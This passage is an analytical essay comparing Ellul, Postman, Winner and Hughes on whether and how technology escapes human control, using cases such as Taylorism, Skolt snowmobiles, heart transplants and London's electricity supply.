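Ellul was also pessimistic about laws to protect personal data. He argued that an honest government would not need them and a dishonest one would ignore them. But most governments are in between, and they obey a law more often when courts or the press scrutinize them. France passed a data protection law in January 1978, after the press exposed a plan to link official files through a single identity number. The law gave citizens rights and set up an authority to enforce them, though it did not stop governments from collecting data.

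### *The Technological Bluff*

In the postscript to *The Technological System*, Ellul promised a book on the system's failures. He published it in 1988 as *Le Bluff technologique*, and the English translation followed two years later. According to the review in Chronicles, he reserved the word "technology" for discourse about technique, so the bluff of the title lies in how people talk. The Acton Institute's review, *Technological Bluff*, describes it as the unspoken assumption that technical progress is good in itself if people use it rightly, and that its benefits will always outweigh its drawbacks. Ellul regarded the right use of technique as a myth. Talk of mastering technology is part of the same bluff, because it calms people while the system keeps growing.

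In *Gambling with Creation*, Dietrich highlights Ellul's image of the world as a giant casino, where distracted gamblers stake everything that matters on a technical jackpot that will solve all their problems. Unlike the sleeping rider, the gamblers are awake and have been given a reason to keep playing.

In *The Technological Bluff*, Ellul (1990) gave computers a darker role than in the earlier book. He argued that they produce ever larger and more fragile systems, and that technical solutions raise more problems than they solve. He also wrote that "the game is lost", and that with the help of computers the technical system "has definitively escaped from control by the human will".

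Ellul reached this seemingly fatalistic view through disappointment. In *Changer de révolution* (1982) he had hoped that automation and small computers might make a real revolution possible, with a much shorter working day, free aid to poor countries and the break-up of the centralized state. He later thought this chance had passed, so he must have believed it had existed. His pessimism was therefore a judgment about what had happened rather than a deduction from the nature of technique.

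Even so, the statement is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the book. According to its prefatory pages, Ellul wanted to wake readers before they passed the point of no return, which makes little sense if they had already passed it. The distinction between system and society may explain the apparent contradiction. He seems to have given up hope of directing the system as a whole but to have believed that some parts of life remained outside it, though perhaps not for much longer. On the last page he wrote of small cracks in which people could still act freely.

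Ellul thought it childish to be "against" technique, like being against an avalanche or cancer. The comparison still leaves room for human action, since villagers can put up barriers against avalanches and refuse to build in their path, and doctors can treat cancer. Both responses depend on looking closely at the danger, which is what Ellul wanted people to do with technique.

### Awareness, freedom and unused power

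Ellul's positive advice starts from an unusual idea of freedom. In the 1964 foreword, he held that circumstances determine people on all sides, and that freedom is the act of overcoming a particular necessity after recognizing it. In his view, neither nature nor law could give people this freedom. A drinker, for example, tends to go on drinking while he is sure he can stop whenever he likes, and takes the first step towards stopping when he admits that he can't. Ellul treated freedom dialectically, refusing to choose between "people are free" and "people are determined" because he thought freedom existed only in the struggle between the two.

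Ellul feared that working with computers would make people worse at holding opposing ideas together, because a computer runs on yes and no and can't do this itself. That doesn't follow, since a system built on yes and no can still represent ideas that are neither, just as a book printed in black on white can describe grey.

Ellul considered becoming aware of technique the first act of freedom, but he did not think awareness would be enough by itself. To the question of how people could rise above technological determinism, he answered in 1964, "I do not yet know." In *The Technological System* he mocked Charles Reich, whose bestseller *The Greening of America* (1970) claimed that a change of consciousness would put people back in charge. Ellul pointed out that engineers were still doing the same engineering, even if they had started to wear the bell-bottoms that delighted Reich.

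In his later work on ethics, Ellul recommended what he called non-power, the decision not to use a power you have. It differs from weakness, because a weak person has no choice. A hospital practises non-power when it could keep a dying patient alive for another month but doesn't, because he has asked to go home. The idea directly contradicts automatism, because it requires people to know of the most efficient method and choose not to use it.

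Ellul's model for this was religious. In *Anarchy and Christianity* (1988), in a passage that Autonomies' *Jacques Ellul* (2023) reprints, he extended conscientious objection from military service to "all the demands and obligations imposed by our society". In an early theological book, *Presence in the Modern World*, he had told Christians to live on the margin of society, "not by rejecting it outright but by sifting it thoroughly". Faith also gave him the outside viewpoint that he thought most modern people lacked. Readers who don't share his faith need to find another such viewpoint, and he gave them little help.

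### Can individuals solve a collective problem?

The main objection to Ellul's advice is that it asks individuals to solve a problem he had defined as collective. If one driver stays at home on Monday, the motorway will be just as full. Ellul had answered the charge of fatalism by saying that individual choices don't alter the general trend, so he can't then rely on them to alter it.

Competition makes the difficulty worse. Non-power is easy for the family with the old stove but very hard for the manufacturers and armies whose rivalry, on Ellul's account, drives technique forward. They could practise it together by agreeing on a limit and sending inspectors to check that everyone keeps to it. But that requires diplomacy and administration, which Ellul expected to strengthen the system.

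He didn't entirely live by this division. In the 1970s he and his friend Bernard Charbonneau campaigned against the French state's plans for mass tourism on the Aquitaine coast, which was ordinary collective action. The programme in *Changer de révolution* was also collective. But he never explained how scattered people who are aware of the problem become a group strong enough to change an industry or a government.

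Recent French scholarship mostly accepts this limit. In 2026, Patrick Chastenet, a political scientist who was Ellul's friend, edited an anthology of four of Ellul's books and *Penser le XXIe siècle avec Jacques Ellul*, a collection of papers from a 2024 conference in Bordeaux marking thirty years since Ellul's death. In *Jacques Ellul*, a review of both volumes, Caraco (2026) judges that Ellul's work is more individual than collective as a guide to action, and should be read first as a call to see clearly. The conference's sympathy for Ellul is to be expected at a commemoration, though Caraco notes that the contributors also point out some of his limits and provocations.

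Chastenet places the fight for freedom at the centre of Ellul's work, and follows Ellul in wanting to strip artificial intelligence of its sacred aura. He objects to talk that presents AI as inevitable. Challenging such talk gives individual awareness a more practical use than Ellul usually claimed for it. Drivers who believe that nothing can be done about traffic jams won't vote for a railway. If enough of them stop believing it, a government may be able to build one, and each of them will have contributed without having to stay at home.

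## How does Postman's account differ from Ellul's?

Postman (1992), in *Technopoly*, traced the loss of control to what people believe about technology, whereas Ellul had traced it to technique itself. The book's subtitle, *The Surrender of Culture to Technology*, implies that people once had the authority they gave up, and much of the book is a history of how Americans lost it. Postman names Ellul only once, in the introduction, among several writers who had already made the case against uncontrolled technology.

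### Tool-using cultures, technocracies and Technopoly

Postman sorted cultures into three types. In one type, the tool-using culture, people invent tools to solve urgent physical problems, such as grinding corn, or to serve religion, art and politics, as when they build a cathedral. A shared religion or view of the world determines what a tool is for and when they may use it. Postman's examples include the code that governed when a samurai could draw each of his two swords, and Pope Innocent II's ban, in the early twelfth century, on Christians using the crossbow against each other. He thought that every culture was of this type until the seventeenth century, however many tools it had. The Romans had aqueducts and sewers, and medieval Europe was full of mills.

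The crossbow is a poor example of a technology under control, because Christian armies went on using it against each other. Richard I of England died in 1199 from a crossbow wound received while besieging a castle in France. Postman admitted some exceptions. For example, Saint Bernard tried to close the mills where prostitutes met their customers, but failed because the economy had come to depend on milling. Tool-using cultures probably differed from later ones more in degree than in kind, as Postman more or less concedes.

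In a technocracy, the impulse to invent drives society, and custom and religion control it only loosely. The clock, the printing press and the telescope prepared the way. Postman considered the telescope the most important, because astronomers used it to show that the earth was not the centre of the universe, which left people wondering whether God took any special interest in them. But Copernicus, Kepler and Galileo wanted truth more than power, and all kept their faith. Postman considered the English philosopher Francis Bacon (1561–1626) the first man of the technocratic age, because Bacon held that science should aim to improve human life through inventions.

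Society took another 150 years to catch up with Bacon. Postman dated the first true technocracy to James Watt's steam engine of 1765, though Watt was improving a machine that mines had used for decades. Postman thought 1776, when Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations*, was just as good a date. Richard Arkwright, a barber by trade, developed the factory system for spinning cotton. By 1780 he controlled twenty factories, where he trained workers, mostly children, to keep pace with the machines.

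In Postman's account, people in the nineteenth century learned how to invent things and lost interest in why they did so. They came to think that if something could be done, it should be. Older beliefs kept some influence, however. Mark Twain lovingly listed the spindles and looms of a cotton mill in Natchez, but he also wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, which celebrates loyalty and life on a raft. Americans still had holy men, a concept of sin and some respect for the old, which gave them grounds to criticize factories.

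A technocracy becomes a Technopoly when such alternatives no longer count. Nobody has to ban them, because they have become "invisible and therefore irrelevant". Postman thought the United States was the only Technopoly so far, though Japan and several European countries were trying to become one. He considered dating its beginning to Henry Ford's car empire or to the Scopes trial of 1925, in which a Tennessee court convicted a teacher for teaching evolution, but settled on the autumn of 1910. Railways in the north-east had asked the Interstate Commerce Commission to let them charge more for freight because their wage bill had risen. Louis Brandeis, the lawyer opposing them, called engineers who testified that the railways could pay the higher wages and still cut costs by adopting scientific management. Frederick W. Taylor's system involved timing workers' movements and replacing their judgment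 with rules.

Taylor published *The Principles of Scientific Management* the following year. Postman thought it was the first explicit statement of a Technopoly's assumptions: that efficiency is the main goal of work and thought, that calculation is better than human judgment, and that anything people can't measure either doesn't exist or has no value. But by Postman's own account, the commission turned the railways down mostly because they were already making enough money. Taylor's ideas matter to Postman's thesis because people later tried them in the armed forces, the law, the home, the church and the school. Postman covers this spread in a single sentence and doesn't show how far any of these attempts got, although his distinction between a technocracy and a Technopoly largely depends on it.

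Postman gave four reasons why technology came to dominate culture in America first. Americans loved novelty, as Alexis de Tocqueville had observed in the 1830s. Their capitalists were unusually bold. Technology plainly delivered comfort and health. And thinkers such as Darwin, Marx and Freud had weakened the older beliefs that might have competed with it. Ellul had also listed conditions that started the process, but he thought it no longer depended on them. Postman's conditions are partly American and were still in force when he wrote, so a country with different habits might avoid the same outcome.

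### Admission and redefinition

The book opens with a story from Plato's *Phaedrus*. The god Theuth offers writing to Thamus, a king in Egypt, and promises that it will improve people's memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that people will stop exercising their memories and will seem wise without being so. Postman thought the king was right about the harm but wrong to see no benefits. He concluded from the story that the form of a technology largely determines how people use it. A culture may keep a technology out, but once people let it in, "it plays out its hand; it does what it is designed to do".

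"Designed" is an odd word here, because in Postman's best examples the effects surprised the designers. Benedictine monks wanted a mechanical clock so that they could pray at regular times, but by 1370 the king of France was ordering Parisians to run their business by the bells of his palace clock. Johann Gutenberg, a devout Catholic, had no idea that his press would help Martin Luther. If inventors can't foresee such effects, the people deciding whether to admit an invention can't either, and Postman called the changes "wildly unpredictable". Anyone following his advice to admit new technologies with open eyes would therefore need knowledge that he says nobody has.

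A society can avoid this problem by admitting a technology on trial. For decades, many American shoe shops used X-ray machines to show customers how their shoes fitted. States began to ban these machines in 1957, but hospitals kept using X-rays. A trial only works, though, if people can stop a technology once it is in use, which seems inconsistent with Postman's principle.

Postman's more original idea is that a new technology changes the meaning of the words people would use to judge it. His example is HAGOTH, a machine that was supposed to reveal whether a telephone caller was lying. It measured stress in the voice and showed green lights for a little stress or red ones for a lot. Anyone who relied on it had in effect accepted that telling the truth means speaking in a steady voice. Postman sees the same pattern in school marks, which he traces to William Farish, a Cambridge tutor who in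 1792 suggested putting a number on the quality of a student's answers. He also sees it in intelligence tests, where a person's score became, for all official purposes, their intelligence.

This helps to explain why human ends come to fit the available means, which Ellul had noticed but not really accounted for. Parents can come to care about scores instead of education without ever deciding to. They only have to keep using the word "education" while schools, newspapers and officials use it to mean scores. If someone then asks whether testing has improved education, the answer will probably be yes, because test scores are now the measure of education.

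But people do notice such changes. They have argued about whether IQ is intelligence since the tests were invented, and HAGOTH disappeared from the market. A new definition probably takes hold when an institution acts on it. A university that selects students by test score gives every applicant a reason to work for the score, including those who think the test is nonsense.

### Too much information

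Postman liked to play a trick on colleagues who hadn't read the morning paper. He would tell them a new study had found that eating chocolate eclairs three times a day helps people lose weight, or that jogging lowers intelligence. About two-thirds believed him, or at least didn't wholly disbelieve him. He offered this more as comedy than as evidence, but he thought it happened because most people no longer had an orderly picture of the world for a strange fact to contradict. He compared their situation to turning over cards from a shuffled pack, where no card is surprising. If the pack were new and still in order, they would be surprised to see the three of diamonds follow the nine of spades.

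In Postman's view, institutions used to keep information under control, mainly by leaving things out. A judge excludes hearsay, a university declines to teach astrology, and parents avoid certain subjects in front of children. Each relies on a theory of its purpose, such as a theory of justice, to decide what to ignore. Printing gave these institutions much more to filter. Within fifty years of Gutenberg's invention, printers had produced more than eight million books. England had 34 schools in 1480 and 444 by 1660, and Postman regarded the growth as partly an effort to organize what people read. Societies then had two centuries to adjust before the telegraph, photography, broadcasting and the computer arrived in fairly quick succession. The telegraph mattered most to him because it turned news into a commodity that newspapers could sell whether or not readers had any use for it.

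As the old filters failed, Americans turned to technical ones: bureaucracy, experts, and devices such as standardized forms and tests. A form excludes whatever doesn't fit in its boxes, much as a judge excludes hearsay. But the judge does so to keep the trial fair, while a bureaucracy, according to Postman, excludes whatever doesn't contribute to efficiency. The technical filters also produce more information, such as reports and memos, which then requires more filters. This loop resembles Ellul's self-augmentation.

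Whether the loop runs out of control depends on how much new work a system generates relative to the work it clears, a ratio that Postman never discusses. Suppose an office system generates 30 new documents for every 100 it clears. Clearing those 30 generates 9 more, then about 3, and the office ends up handling roughly 143 documents for every original 100. The extra work is a nuisance, but it is limited. If the system generated 110 documents for every 100 it cleared, the pile would grow for ever. An e-mail filter that removes junk clearly generates less work than it clears, while some systems of official reporting may generate more.

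Postman also claimed that very few political, social or personal problems come from a lack of information. He had a point about famine and family breakdown, but his description of Technopoly as a form of "cultural AIDS" weakens his claim, because doctors in 1981 didn't know what caused AIDS. Researchers had to identify the virus before blood banks could start screening for it in 1985.

### Computers, artificial intelligence and the agentic shift

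Postman called the computer the near-perfect machine for Technopoly. In his chapter on it, he drew heavily on Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Some users refused to believe they were talking to a machine. Weizenbaum eventually withdrew the program and wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), in which he attacked the assumption that whatever a computer can do, it should do. Postman shared this objection, but he didn't go as far as Weizenbaum, who thought computers mostly performed unimportant functions ingeniously. Postman allowed that the future might prove that judgment wrong.

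Postman's main target was John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and claimed that even a thermostat has beliefs. When the philosopher John Searle asked which beliefs, McCarthy answered that his thermostat had three, which were that the room was too hot, too cold, or just right. Postman replied that McCarthy had changed the meaning of "belief" from an inner state of mind to what something does. In Postman's view, McCarthy was also treating simulating an idea as the same thing as having one, and denying that minds are biological. Postman saw a slide from saying that people resemble machines in some respects, to saying that they are machines, and finally to saying that machines are people.

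He was right that McCarthy's usage leaves a lot out. A person who believes that the room is too hot can wonder why, or realize that they have a fever. But using a word loosely can still be helpful. If someone puts a bag of ice next to the thermostat, saying that the thermostat "thinks" the room is cold lets us predict that the heating will come on.

Postman also claimed that machines can simulate human mental life in limited respects but can never duplicate it, because meaning includes feelings and sensations that people can't always put into symbols. He gave little argument that they never could. ELIZA understood nothing, but that is weak evidence about programs that work in other ways, and today's language models do far more than rearrange a sentence. Whether any of them feels anything is a separate question, and his argument about control doesn't depend on the answer.

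Postman's argument concerns an "agentic shift", in which people transfer responsibility for an outcome from themselves to a more abstract agent. He thought grammar made this easier. "We use the computer to calculate" becomes "The computer calculates", and a computer that calculates can presumably also miscalculate or refuse. A bank teller who says they can't give a customer their balance because "the computers are down" implies that nobody at the bank is responsible. When this happens, he wrote, "we have relinquished control", even though the computer may have done exactly what its programmers intended.

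Postman borrowed the term "agentic shift" from the psychologist Stanley Milgram. In Milgram's experiments at Yale, an experimenter told volunteers to give electric shocks to a victim, who was secretly an accomplice and received none. About 65 per cent obeyed. The parallel is loose because the volunteers took orders from a man in the room, whereas the teller has only a screen. Although he used Milgram's term, Postman denied two chapters later that the experiments were science, called their conclusion a commonplace, and pointed out that Milgram couldn't explain the 35 per cent who refused. Those refusals suggest that the agentic shift is common but not inevitable. An institution might make it rarer by requiring a named official to sign and explain each decision.

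Postman thought the shift suited bureaucrats, who could present their decisions as the computer's. He compared "The computer shows" to "It is God's will", and admitted that as an administrator he had occasionally blamed the computer himself. Nobody had ever replied "Garbage in, garbage out." He suggested that Adolf Eichmann, who organized the transport of Jews to the death camps, might never have had to answer for his actions if he had been able to blame computers.

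That seems unlikely, because Eichmann did blame his superiors and the narrowness of his job, and an Israeli court hanged him anyway. In another of the chapter's examples, a self-copying program disabled about 6,000 computers in November 1988, and newspapers wrote of infection, quarantine and vaccines, as if a disease had broken out. But in 1990 an American court convicted Robert Morris, the graduate student who had written the program. In both cases prosecutors had the time and the motive to find the person responsible. A customer at a bank counter usually has neither, so the shift is likely to work best in small, routine decisions.

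In this chapter Postman also argued that the computer had so far changed very little, which fits poorly with the rest of the book. He had compared a new technology to a new species in a habitat, which changes everything around it. But if printing was the gunpowder of the mind, he wrote, the computer was its "talcum powder". He thought the computer had strengthened banks, armies and tax offices as they were, and drawn attention away from whether they were doing the right things.

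### Surrender and self-direction

Postman and Ellul differ on most of the points that matter for control:

| | Ellul | Postman |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | All methods aimed at efficiency | Technologies, including tests and polls, and beliefs about them |
| Place | Every industrial country, capitalist or communist | The United States first |
| Main pressure | Competition, and links between techniques | Enthusiasm, weak traditions and too much information |
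| Can a society refuse? | Hardly ever | Yes, before it admits the technology |
| Outside standpoint | Christian faith | Religion, history and the founding ideals of America |

At times Postman sounds just like Ellul, as when he warned that technique tends to become autonomous, like a robot that no longer obeys its master. But the example that led him to this warning, the origin of modern management, involves many choices by individual people. Sylvanus Thayer, who took over the military academy at West Point in 1817, graded cadets with numbers and ran the academy through written reports. Two of his graduates liked the system and took it with them. Daniel Tyler set production norms for every job in an armoury in 1832, and George Whistler organized a railway on similar lines in 1839. The method spread because people copied it from one setting to another, so no inner law of technique is needed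 to explain its spread.

His figures on medicine allow a more direct comparison. American surgeons performed six times as many heart bypass operations per head as English ones, though life expectancy in the two countries was about the same. Ellul's view implies that surgeons with the same technique will use it in much the same way. Postman attributed the difference to the American taste for aggressive treatment, insurers who paid doctors for procedures instead of time, and patients who might sue a doctor for leaving out a test. One doctor estimated that six in ten of the brain scans he ordered were unnecessary.

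Life expectancy depends on many things besides surgery, and English hospitals had less money, so the figures don't prove that the extra operations were useless. But they do suggest that culture and payment strongly affect how people use a technology. This supports Postman against Ellul, but it also counts against Postman's own principle that a technology plays out its hand, since the bypass operation was evidently used differently in England.

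The two also disagree about why people adopt new technology. Ellul's manufacturer adopts a better machine because his rivals will ruin him if he doesn't, even if he hates it. Postman's Americans adopt new things because they expect everyone to benefit, and he called the result "a culture conspiring against itself". Changing people's minds may be enough when the pressure comes from enthusiasm, but it will achieve little when the pressure comes from competition, unless the rivals can reach an agreement. Both pressures exist, and the balance presumably varies. An army buying missiles is closer to Ellul's case, and a school buying computers because they seem modern is closer to Postman's.

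### The resistance fighter and the curriculum

Postman saw enthusiasm as the problem, so he proposed to educate people out of it. He advised people to be "loving resistance fighters". By "loving" he meant staying attached to the stories and symbols that once made the United States the hope of the world, and he recalled the Chinese students who built a model of the Statue of Liberty in Tiananmen Square. The resistance consists mostly of habits of mind. Resistance fighters ignore an opinion poll until they know what the pollsters asked and why, don't treat efficiency as the main goal of human relations, and take religion and family loyalty seriously. They keep enough distance from any technology that it always seems a little strange and never inevitable.

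Postman also suggested asking whose power and freedom a technology will increase and whose it will reduce. If a school buys software that marks essays, the headteacher can compare every class on one scale, while teachers lose some of their freedom to reward an odd but brilliant answer. These effects don't settle whether the school should buy the software, but a salesman who focuses on saving time probably won't mention them.

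For the culture as a whole, he proposed a school curriculum built around the "ascent of humanity", a theme he took from the scientist and writer Jacob Bronowski. Every teacher would teach the history of their subject, so that children would see knowledge as something people had struggled over and might still change. Schools would add courses in the philosophy of science, how language shapes meaning, the history of technology and comparative religion. Arts teaching would concentrate on the past, because pupils got plenty of popular culture elsewhere.

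This programme is more collective than Ellul's non-power, and a government could adopt it. Its weakness is that it relies on schools, which Postman counted among the defences that had already broken down. He thought that television was displacing the printed word in the classroom and that teachers no longer shared an idea of what education was for. A culture that had surrendered to technology would also have to choose a curriculum designed to end that surrender. Postman did not believe the programme could halt Technopoly, and hoped only to start a serious conversation.

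### Owners and interests

Horning argues in *The postman always rings twice* that this emphasis on education conceals the real conflict, which is between groups with material interests. In Horning's view, Postman stops short of criticizing capitalism and hides that conflict by describing technological change as a clash between ways of knowing. Resistance then becomes a private struggle with one's own worst instincts. Horning also finds Postman fatalistic about human nature, especially in the earlier book on television, where people simply prefer amusement to effort. If people always had that preference, changing what schools teach would not help.

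The opening chapter of *Technopoly* partly answers the charge that Postman's account hides owners and interests. Postman wrote that every new technology has winners and losers. He said the computer had given more power to armies, airlines, banks and tax agencies, while steelworkers, teachers, garage mechanics and bricklayers had got junk mail, closer surveillance and decisions they couldn't understand. In his account, the winners encouraged the losers to be enthusiastic by telling them that a home computer would help them balance a chequebook or keep track of recipes. He also said entrepreneurs exploited American optimism because they knew it was bad business to reveal the drawbacks of change. Later he blamed the great industrialists for persuading Americans that nothing from the past was worth preserving if it stood in the way of innovation.

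But he made little use of it. He immediately added that there was no well-planned conspiracy, since even the winners often can't tell early on who will gain most. That is reasonable, but a bank doesn't need to foresee the whole future of computing to know that it wants its customers' records. The medical chapter has the same gap. He explained that insurers made it more profitable to scan a patient with a headache than to talk to them, but he didn't propose paying doctors differently. In his final chapter he did call every technology the product of an economic and political context, and he mentioned laws and policies with approval, including legal restrictions on computers, before returning to the schools.

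Horning's complaint is therefore fair about the remedies but only partly fair about the diagnosis. It also applies to Postman's prose. He warned that the sentence "The computer calculates" relieves people of responsibility, but he also wrote that "technology imperiously commandeers our most important terminology", which has much the same effect. Ellul at least explained in a footnote that such phrases were shorthand. For the word "intelligence", Postman could identify some of the people responsible. He named Lewis Terman as the man who did most to promote IQ tests in America, and Terman needed schools and employers willing to use the scores.

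## How can technology be out of control if it has no will?

Machines and methods have no will of their own. Engineers design machines, managers buy them and officials license them. So it seems technology can't escape control, and people who complain about it are really complaining about whoever is in charge. Ellul and Postman invited this objection by writing as if technique or technology could demand, refuse and judge.

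In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) tried to keep the substance of Ellul's argument without depending on language that treats technology as a thing with a will. He had some sympathy for such language, since social scientists also write about "society" and "bureaucracy" as if they were things. But he granted that people think, decide and act at every step. He compared the problem to a crisis of steering in a car, where someone is still at the wheel but no longer has the simple relationship to the car that a user has to a tool.

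Karl Marx had put the objection more sharply. He described the factory of his day as a mechanical monster, but one with a master, the capitalist, who used its power for his own profit. Winner pointed out that Ellul disagreed with Marx on this point. In Ellul's view, an elite's privileges don't prove that it steers anything, and may show only that it has "a comfortable seat for the ride".

To determine whether people in power are in control, Winner proposed asking "What governs?" instead of "Who governs?" The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* quotes a passage in which he asks whether certain conditions prevail regardless of the character of the people who hold power. One could test this roughly by replacing those people. If a new board of directors with quite different values makes much the same decisions as the old one, the directors' circumstances explain more than their wishes do.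 If the new board runs the company differently, the old board was in control.

### Drift

Winner used the term "technological drift" for what happens when people introduce many innovations, each for a narrow purpose, and the innovations interact in ways nobody planned. One of his cases comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the district for fishing trips, and the herders soon bought their own to replace skis and dog sleds. They could now do the annual roundup in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept the animals used to people, and the reindeer went wild. The herds also shrank, possibly because the chases put too much strain on pregnant females. Snowmobiles cost money to buy and run, and many families had to sell their animals and leave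 herding. A highly equal community quickly became divided into winners and losers.

Nobody chose the changes that followed the herders' decision to use snowmobiles. Winner distinguished choices from adaptive responses, which people make to conditions that earlier choices created. Once the neighbours' snowmobiles had made the reindeer wild, a herder on skis could hardly round them up, so a family that foresaw the trouble couldn't have avoided it just by keeping its skis. The herders would have had to agree on a limit early, while the snowmobile still looked like a clear improvement.

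Winner thought that some unintended effects could be foreseen. Anyone could have predicted that cities would get noisier, and planners could have limited the noise before it damaged people's health. He wrote that unintended consequences are "not not intended", because the original plans seldom include anything to prevent them. He thought modern societies even rely on not knowing the consequences, an attitude he called "a voluntary determinism". They expect an invention to bring benefits beyond its original purpose, so they think it backward to ask for a full list of results in advance.

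Drift also causes trouble for democratic politics, which depends on people organizing to defend their interests. The families who would lose their herds had no reason to organize before the snowmobiles came, because they didn't know they would lose them. Afterwards they could ask for compensation, but not for a different decision. Winner compared this to closing the barn door after the horses have left. A group of American experts had proposed studying new technologies in advance, warning the people they might affect, and having someone make the strongest possible case against each one. Winner doubted that more data would solve the problem. He may have been too dismissive, since the Skolts could have used a report from another district where herders had already owned snowmobiles for five years.

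### What a working system requires

Winner's second process, the technological imperative, concerns effects that people have to bring about on purpose. Once they have chosen a means to a result they want, they also have to supply whatever that means needs to work. He stressed that this involves no occult force. One of his examples is the heart transplant. Hearts became scarce only after surgeons learned to transplant them, and hospitals then needed a way to get them.

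The case had a further effect that Winner didn't discuss. Surgeons needed hearts in good condition, and the most suitable donors were people whose brains had permanently stopped working while machines kept their blood circulating. In 1968, less than a year after the first human heart transplant, a Harvard committee proposed that doctors treat such patients as dead. One of its stated reasons was that the older criteria caused controversy over obtaining organs. American states later wrote similar definitions into law. Nobody developing heart transplants had meant to redefine death, but the operation gave doctors and legislators a strong reason to do so.

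Japan, however, had no law that let surgeons take hearts from brain-dead donors until 1997. Japanese patients suffered from the delay, and some had to go abroad for the operation. A country therefore had to change its definition of death only if it wanted heart transplants.

Winner argued that such conditions become hard to escape when people depend on a system for their survival. A society that heats, lights and feeds itself with electricity has to build enough power stations, and anyone who questions this will seem malicious or mad. But the need for electricity doesn't determine whether a government uses coal, nuclear or wind power, or how much electricity is enough.

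Winner also admitted that this logic isn't unique to technology. Having a child commits parents to years of further actions that they can't list beforehand, and he thought having a technology was very similar. The comparison makes the imperative easy to understand, but also somewhat less menacing. Parents have fewer options than before, but most would not say they had lost control of their lives to an alien power.

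### Reverse adaptation

People ordinarily decide what they want and then look for a tool to achieve it. Winner coined the term "reverse adaptation" for the opposite, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". Ellul saw this drift of purposes in his last chapter, and Postman traced it to the changing meanings of words. One of Winner's examples is the vogue for speed-reading courses, whose students learned to judge their reading by words per minute, a measure that penalizes stopping to think.

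Winner thought reverse adaptation takes several forms in large organizations. Managers buy up suppliers to avoid depending on a market, influence the agencies that are supposed to regulate them, and advertise to create demand for what they already know how to make. They may also look for a new mission when the old one runs out. Winner's example was NASA, the American space agency, which proposed a space shuttle, a new kind of aircraft, journeys to the planets and colonies on asteroids after its astronauts had reached the moon. According to Winner, the basic argument was always that the country should not break up such a fine team of people and equipment. NASA had been a means of reaching the moon, but now its supporters wanted to preserve NASA itself and were flexible about where it went next.

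Winner slipped back into Ellul's shorthand here. He wrote of "the system" fearing extinction and returning to the political arena, though he said he meant the combined behaviour of a large group of people and machines. The story can easily be told about people instead, none of whom had to believe that the country needed an asteroid colony. The engineers wanted to keep their jobs, the contractors wanted orders, and politicians from Houston and Los Angeles wanted to protect their local economies.

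The restatement also shows more clearly how much resistance they met. NASA cancelled the last three moon landings it had planned, and its share of federal spending fell from over 4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent in 1975. The agency survived and got its shuttle, but Congress and the president plainly had some control over it.

Reverse adaptation may be stronger where nobody lobbies for it. Winner reported that teachers had told the College Board, which runs the main American university entrance tests, that schools would not value writing if the tests left it out. The Board had a machine that scored pencil marks, and teachers and pupils adjusted to that, even though the Board had not decided that writing was unimportant. It added a compulsory essay in 2005, roughly thirty years later, and has since dropped it.

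### Momentum

Winner explained how people lose control of a technology, but he said less about when. The American historian Thomas Hughes addressed that question with the concept of technological momentum, which he developed in *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electrification in the United States, Britain and Germany. As *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) summarizes the book, technology's course depends on social pressures as well as on what the materials and the science allow, so it does not drive itself. But large systems become harder to change as they grow. The Society Pages attributes this to physical and psychological commitments, since people invest money in factories and years of their lives in careers.

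Simple arithmetic explains the physical side. Suppose an old power station cost 4 cents per unit of electricity to build and costs 6 cents to run, while a new design would cost 8 cents for both. Someone starting from nothing would choose the new design, because 8 is less than 10. But the owner of the old station can't recover the 4 cents already spent, so the owner reasonably compares 6 with 8 and keeps the old station open. The better design won't replace it until the old station wears out or the new design's cost falls below 6 cents.

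Hughes's best evidence that young systems are open to choice comes from London. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) compares it with Chicago early in the twentieth century. Chicago had a single electricity system with a few large, cheap power stations, while Greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies. A Londoner might use different kinds of electricity to make toast, work at the office and read at home. British engineers were as good as any, and they used American and German equipment as well as their own. London's supply was fragmented because laws that Parliament had passed since 1882 kept it within the boundaries of local authorities. The engineers complained that these boundaries were "mostly of medieval ecclesiastical origin". In American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an interview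 from the 1980s, Hughes explained that the British valued their local governments and were protecting them.

London's patchwork of electricity systems made power expensive, and people used little of it. In 1926 Parliament changed course and set up a board to build a national grid, which meant converting whole districts to a common frequency. By then the patchwork had gained momentum, and it was in nobody's interest to convert first. Momentum favours whatever people have already built, which isn't necessarily the most efficient method, whereas Ellul's automatism would suggest that the most efficient method prevails. The grid also shows that a government can change an old system if it is willing to pay.

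In *Technological momentum*, Hughes (1994) offered the concept of momentum as a compromise between scholars who think technology shapes society and those who think society shapes technology. In his view, society has more influence over a technological system when the system is young, and the system has more influence over society as it gets older.

Hughes also explained how systems grow without an overall plan. When engineers improve some parts of a system, another part falls behind, and inventors work on fixing it. He called the lagging part a reverse salient, a term he took from a lecture on the battle of Verdun. For instance, shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and installed electric motors, and both interfered with the magnetic compass. Naval guns also gained range, so a small compass error could make a shell miss by more. Elmer Sperry and other inventors solved the problem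 with the gyrocompass, which doesn't rely on magnetism. This account is very close to Ellul's self-augmentation, but Hughes added that governments engaged in an arms race paid for the research.

*Momentum*, an essay on the website of the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, applies the idea to the car. Americans built distant suburbs because they had cars, and their cities dismantled much of their public transport. A family in such a suburb now needs a car even if it would prefer a tram, and the city can't easily run a tram to people who live so far apart. The essay's other example, the electricity industry's attachment to huge central power stations, is now out of date, because solar panels have become so cheap that households and companies have installed them in enormous numbers. In the arithmetic above, the cost of the new design fell below 6.

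Managers sometimes notice momentum and try to avoid it. Hughes told American Heritage about a friend, a major inventor, whose employer encouraged him to leave and paid for him to set up his own workshop, because the company thought its bureaucracy would stifle him.

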